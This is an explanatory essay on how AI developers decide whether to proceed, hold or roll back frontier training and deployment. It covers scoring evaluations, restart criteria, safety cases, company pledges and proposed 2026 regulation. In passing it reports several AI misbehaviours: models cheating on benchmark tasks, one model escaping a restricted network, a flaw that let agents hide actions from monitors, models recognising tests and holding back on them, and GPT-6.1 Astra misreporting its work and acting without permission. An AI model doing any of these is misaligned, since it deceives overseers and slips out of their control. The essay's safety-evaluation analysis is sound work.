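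It's not obvious how to score runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly once, fails honestly three times and cheats six times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Had the evaluators blocked the cheating, each of the six runs could have succeeded or failed, so the honest rate lies between 10% and 70%. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

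METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for comparing how well models do honest work. At a gate, this rule can dangerously understate a model's capability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. Evaluators could instead calculate the score twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success, and treat the result as unknown if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the limit. They should then block the shortcut and run the task again. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help.

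The written rule also has to specify which part of the interval counts. Even when cheating is scored as failure, the interval extends to 40 hours, so a gate requiring the whole interval to be below 24 hours would have held the model back. METR didn't consider any of the three results robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

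### Running out of hard tasks

METR's suite was not built to judge performance on tasks that take people about 24 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model solves three of five such tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 15% to 95%. More attempts at the same five tasks would not narrow that interval much.

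In January, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But the Mythos Preview estimate, made about two months later, still had an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the human completion times may inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and that correcting them could lower these horizons by about 30%. It could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

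A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the task suite. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a horizon of 11.3 hours on software tasks would correspond to about 7 to 17 minutes on these visual tasks. Evaluators who tested a model only on visual tasks could badly underestimate what it can do with a command line.

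### Faulty tasks and refusals

Broken tasks lower a score, and the effect is easy to miss. If 15 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 70, it has solved 82% of the solvable tasks. With a threshold of 80%, the corrected score is above the threshold even though the raw score is well below it. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well short of 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answers. They also warn against overly rigid marking, such as rejecting a correct answer because it is in different units.

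Tests can also become too easy to separate strong models, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to replace benchmarks when this happens.

The Forum also advises developers to distinguish refusals from inability. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, fails 25 and refuses 30, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 45 to 75, so evaluators can't tell whether it would reach an alert level of 50. They can test a version without safety training, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that such versions sometimes score lower than safety-trained ones, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also damages the model's abilities. Testing both versions and using the higher score is safer.

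### Checks before a score reaches a gate

The limits in these checks should be in writing before the test, like the pass mark itself.

| Check | What the evaluators do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right model | Compare the tested version with the one that will take the next step | The versions differ and nobody has measured by how much |
| Enough elicitation | Try better tools, more attempts and a larger budget | The last round of work still raised the score noticeably |
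| Fine-tuning | Train on a few correct examples and test on fresh tasks | The score rises past the alert level, or nobody can supply examples |
| Holding back | Remove signs of the test, and add noise to the weights | The score rises in either case |
| Refusals | Count them separately from failures | Counting them as successes would change the decision |
| Cheating | Read a sample of runs and every surprising success | The decision depends on how the evaluators count those runs |
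| Sound tasks | Have someone solve each task, and review the marking | Broken tasks could account for the distance to the limit |
| Enough hard tasks | Count the tasks near and above the limit | Too few remain to tell a model below the limit from one above it |

If a low score fails any of these checks, evaluators should record the result as "unknown", not "below threshold". Otherwise, a worse test would let more models pass the gate. The distinction matters most when the team is in a hurry.

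A failed check does not invalidate evidence of danger the way it invalidates evidence of safety. If the system succeeded at a task at the threshold without cheating, that result still counts, however poor the prompts were.

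## Deciding whether to proceed, hold or go back

After evaluators have checked a score, or a run has been aborted, the developer can take the planned step, take a smaller one, hold the model where it is until better safeguards are ready, or go back to an earlier model.

In the earlier safety-buffer example, a 4x step was safe if the starting score was 38 or less, a 2x step was safe if it was 50 or less, and no step was safe if it was 62 or more. Suppose a developer with those limits plans a 4x step.

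| Result at the gate | Decision |
|---|---|
| 36, as forecast | Take the 4x step |
| 47, as forecast | Take a 2x step and test again |
| 63 | Hold until stronger safeguards are in place |
| 47, but the agent left its test network during the run | Go back to rebuilt machines, and to a checkpoint from before the escape if the model was in training |
| 20, when the forecast was 45 | Record "unknown" and repeat the test |

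A hold makes sense only if the model is safe where it is. If the fault may be in the model or the machines around it, waiting won't fix it. In July, OpenAI went back only partway, rebuilding a compromised server but not returning to an earlier checkpoint of the model.

The length of a hold should depend on how much each extra week reduces the expected harm. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a hidden fault will do as much harm as 100 weeks of delay, and each week of repairs halves that chance. The first week cuts the expected harm from the equivalent of 8 weeks of delay to 4, the second to 2, and the third to 1. A fourth would save only half a week's worth, less than the delay it adds, so the hold should last two or three weeks. But a developer that bears all of the delay and only a tenth of the harm would save itself only 0.4 weeks' worth in the first week, so it has no selfish reason to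 hold.

thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI starts from the position that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks other businesses are entitled to a guarantee that the training won't interfere with them. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were small enough for OpenAI to pay for and OpenAI did pay. That would bring the developer's calculation closer to everyone else's, but it doesn't help with harm too large for any company to pay for.

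### Writing the restart criteria first

A team with a paused training run wants to restart it, and without written criteria it will be tempted to accept the first encouraging result. Suppose a developer pauses training because its monitors flag more than 2% of an agent's runs. After a repair, it makes 100 new runs and restarts training if the monitors flag at most one. If the repair did nothing and the true flag rate is still 3%, the model passes about 19% of the time. If the developer can make another repair and try again after each failure, the model has a 66% chance of passing within five attempts even if none of the repairs work.

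The standard for restarting should therefore be stricter than the standard for stopping, and the number of attempts to meet it should be fixed. If the developer requires 300 runs with nothing flagged, the same model passes about 0.01% of the time. The best time to agree on these rules is before the first run, when nobody is losing money because of a pause.

When the original event was rare, it takes many clean runs to show that a repair worked. To show with 95% confidence that escapes have become rarer than the one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's review, a developer would need about 70,000 runs without an escape. Having people or agents attack the repaired environment is quicker, but someone then has to judge how many flaws the attackers missed.

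Two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and both find 10 of the same ones, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If they have only three in common, the estimated total is 100, and about 68 remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams of agents built on the same model would probably overlook the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A restart criterion could limit the estimated number of remaining flaws and require that at least one team come from outside the company.

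The criteria should also name the person who approves the restart and require an explanation of what went wrong. The first step after a restart should be smaller than the one that failed, because the developer has learned that its forecasts or its containment were worse than it thought.

### Four decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made four decisions in 2026 that can be compared with these criteria.

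| Decision | Trigger | Evidence required to go on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about cyber risks | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At least 10 days, until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet from a restricted environment | Repairs, and attempts by teams of agents to break out | About 11 days, until 1 October |
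| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse alignment results than the previous model | Not applicable, because OpenAI cancelled the release | Permanent for this version |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy the company | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest run was on hold and restarted it ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. This is the closest of the four to a staged evaluation, because the evidence came from a weaker version of the same step. The approach can catch problems in the large run only if they also appear in small ones, so it would miss an ability or habit that emerges only with more training.

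During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had also found flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A criterion requiring outside confirmation would have kept that training paused for longer or brought the reviewers in sooner.

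GPT-6.1 Astra failed a comparison with its predecessor. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to go back to the same base model and apply new reinforcement learning. This would discard the training stage that may have caused the trouble and keep the expensive base model.

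"No worse than the last model" is an easy criterion to apply because it needs no absolute threshold. But if a developer tolerates a drop of 3 points each time to allow for noise, five successive models can lose 15 points in total without any of them failing. Also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one would prevent this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision to hold back a model part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked it. If so, safety and commercial interests both favored holding it back, and the case is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a misaligned model that customers wanted.

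Anthropic said that no incident or suspected incident prompted its delay, which it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Global News reports that the company has moved more people to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of repairs is weak evidence of safety unless somebody also estimates how many problems remain, and outsiders can't check whether a company is "satisfied". The delay is partial because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time.

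In all four cases, the company decided for itself whether to stop, and in the two that have ended with a restart, it also decided when to resume.

### Arguing that a step is safe enough

In aviation and nuclear power, an operator usually has to make a safety case before proceeding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, and a lack of evidence counts against the developer.

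A safety case for a five-day run on an isolated cyber range might start from the claim that the run poses no unacceptable risk to outsiders. Three arguments could support it:

- The network has no route to the internet. An engineer has tried to get out since the last change to it.
- If there is a route after all, the monitors will notice an escape in time to stop the run. They did so in surprise drills.
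- The model rarely looks for a way out. It did so in few of the runs that tested for this.

A reviewer can challenge each part separately, for example by asking whether the drills resembled anything this model would do. The case also depends on the setting. If the evaluators connect a package server to the network, the first argument no longer holds, and they need a new case even though the model is the same.

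A safety case can also be wrong in a way that its own numbers don't reflect. Let p be the chance of harm if the argument is sound, a the chance that it is unsound, and q the chance of harm in that case. The overall chance is

(1 − a)p + aq.

Suppose the safety case puts the chance of harm, p, at 0.001%, but there is a 2% chance that the case relies on a false assumption, which would raise the chance of harm to 10%. The overall chance of harm is then about 0.2%, 200 times the safety case's figure, and further work to reduce p would barely lower it. Reviewers should look for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false. In Anthropic's incidents, this was the belief that the network was sealed.

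On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that they rest on containment, monitoring and alignment training, which roughly match the first, second and third arguments in the example. Under the guidelines, developers should ensure that training doesn't reward models for cheating, attack their own test environments, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also measure how often models recognise a test and set a level that blocks further progress. For example, a limit of 10% would have stopped the training run mentioned earlier, in which that rate rose to 20.6%.

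OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the test environments, subject to a safety analysis. The strongest checkpoint will find the most flaws but is also the most likely to escape through one, so it makes sense to start with a weaker checkpoint and fix the flaws it finds before using a stronger one.

thezvi lists the procedural parts, which include a written record of dissent, the ability to roll back, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and some of the technical staff, because people at one level of management may share the same incentives. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something stopped it. This would give evaluators far more data, since attempts are more common than successes.

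OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release, and it was still working on a framework to codify them two days before it resumed frontier training. thezvi thinks full compliance with the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of risks covers only those somebody has thought of.

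Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, go further and argue for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. An engineer arguing that a bridge will stand can rely on tested theories of steel and load, but the claim in the example, that a model rarely looks for a way out, relies on runs in which the model may have detected that it was being watched. Writing the argument down shows reviewers how much depends on that evidence, but doesn't make the evidence stronger.

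### Whether written criteria bind

METR compared the first company policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stronger protections than the one below, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not fully define ASL-4. The policy included general capability thresholds but not the detailed warning-sign evaluations Anthropic had promised.

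Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It disputed that it could change its commitments at any time, since its board has to approve changes in consultation with a separate trust. The change was public, although readers had to find it in a marked-up document linked from the policy's web page. In this case Anthropic didn't lower an alert level to let a particular model through, but it hadn't specified the warning signs that evaluators would need at the next gate.

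In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. The same reasoning applies between companies, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the world gets the same abilities with worse safeguards.

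Critics can reply that a pledge with this exception lapses when it is hardest to keep. A developer with a long lead can pause without losing much, while one in a close race is under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Obsolete asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. It quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who predicted in 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI got close to human level, when competition would take over. It also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

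The companies' actions later in 2026 don't clearly support either side. Nine months after giving up the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model, with rivals close behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. With Astra on hold, OpenAI had to work out the safeguards that its own rule for Critical models required. So a company may go beyond its policy or be unprepared to carry it out.

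Developers need to revise their criteria as they learn. If they applied each new version only to models whose training starts after its adoption, they couldn't revise the criteria to rescue a particular model. A model already at a gate would have to meet the old criteria, and if one of these had turned out to be meaningless, the developer would have to say so publicly before dropping that criterion.

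Competition can undermine written criteria in two ways. Some developers might be willing to wait if they knew that their rivals were waiting too, and outside inspectors could give them reliable information about one another. Others might prefer to carry on while their rivals wait, and inspection alone would only confirm that they had broken the rules. OpenAI places itself in the first group, saying that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Amodei evidently expects some companies to be in the second group, because he thinks only a law can ensure that most of them comply.

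### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei published his essay on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement a few hours later. Under both proposals, companies would use shared gates instead of private ones.

Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Like OpenAI's chief scientist, they would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and the first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor a model.

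Requiring monitorability first is sensible, since a developer that can't see what a model is doing will have trouble showing anything else about it. But limits that can rise with confidence in safety would be open to the same pressure as company policies unless someone independent judged that confidence. The statement says that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, but it doesn't say whose. One candidate is a standards body that, according to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, though it would be judging the companies that founded it.

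*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report from Mynavi News, summarises Amodei's five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait before using a model to help improve its successors. Finally, a model that reached a given level of ability would need matching safeguards. The authorities could use a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards fell short.

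The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal would let an agency block or withdraw dangerous models, roughly as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Attention to training matters for a staged evaluation because several of the riskiest steps in 2026 came long before release. An inspector who saw only finished models would have had no part in the decisions about ExploitGym, the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

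### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a much more capable model helps improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, counted from the end of training, for models that advance the frontier. During the wait, it may still use a model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

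The wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year, even if research and training took no time at all.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

If a model generation currently takes four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and probably by less, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait. The wait would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks, so it would slow an acceleration while having little effect on ordinary progress. But the wait limits only the number of generations, and four a year could still be too many if each brought a larger improvement than the last.

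Evaluators also need the time for testing. The AI Security Institute's light and standard tiers both fit into 14 days only if everything goes quickly. A wait of 60 to 90 days leaves time for the most thorough tier and for repeating any test that gives an unclear result. Global News sees the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one.

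A developer could weaken the rule by improving its models in increments too small to count as a major advance. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%, but each might be too small to trigger a wait. The rule would have to be based on the total change since the last model that completed its waiting period, just as a developer should compare each model with a fixed earlier one.

### Inspectors inside the companies

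In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's who check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited restrictions. OpenAI made the same commitment, and METR began its work at Anthropic in October.

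An embedded evaluator could answer several questions that the 2026 pauses left open, such as whether a repair works or whether the restart criteria existed before the restart. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't stop a run, but they can tell the public that a company has ignored its own criteria, which may be enough to make a company that cares about its reputation follow them.

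Anthropic's June framework would legally require independent evaluation, including for companies that care less about safety. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several state laws already require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but that AI is now progressing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

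thezvi supports such duties but doubts that they will have much effect unless the law also says who judges the reports and what happens after a bad one. He accuses Anthropic itself of writing one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows, and expects that less careful companies would do worse. A six-monthly report also comes too late for most gates. With a 60-day wait, a developer could get through three generations between one report and the next.

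Amodei would leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations. This would raise the share of the harm that a developer counts when deciding how long to hold. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay for half the harm would gain 2 weeks' worth from the first week of repairs and break even on the second.

### Objections to legal limits

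Some critics distrust the people who would run the system. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large laboratories to write rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow. The size limits in Anthropic's June framework would spare start-ups, but a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

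Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the auditors would come from organisations with close ties to Anthropic. Whether or not this is true, any auditor that depends on a company for access and future work has a reason to judge it leniently. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself and rotating them between companies.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, that the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids arguments over whether safeguards are sufficient, but it still needs a test for when a system is too powerful. Evaluators would face the same trouble with elicitation and forecasting as at any other gate, and they would also have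 to apply the test before the system existed.

Foreign competition is the objection Amodei takes most seriously. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new generation of models had to wait 90 days and rivals didn't wait, that lead could disappear within two to four generations. This is a worst case, because previous models would go on working during each wait. Amodei wants export controls on chips to preserve the lead, and international coordination so that rivals slow down too.

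A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a model improving its successor. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks whether a rule against self-improvement would cover a coding agent that tidies a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but he finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before it works on its successor. He also asks who would set the criteria for that evaluation.

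For a waiting period, legislators could avoid a general definition by listing the forbidden uses, such as writing training code, producing or grading training data, and choosing which experiments to run. An embedded evaluator could check the company's access logs for these uses. The list would need regular updates, because developers would soon find uses it didn't mention.
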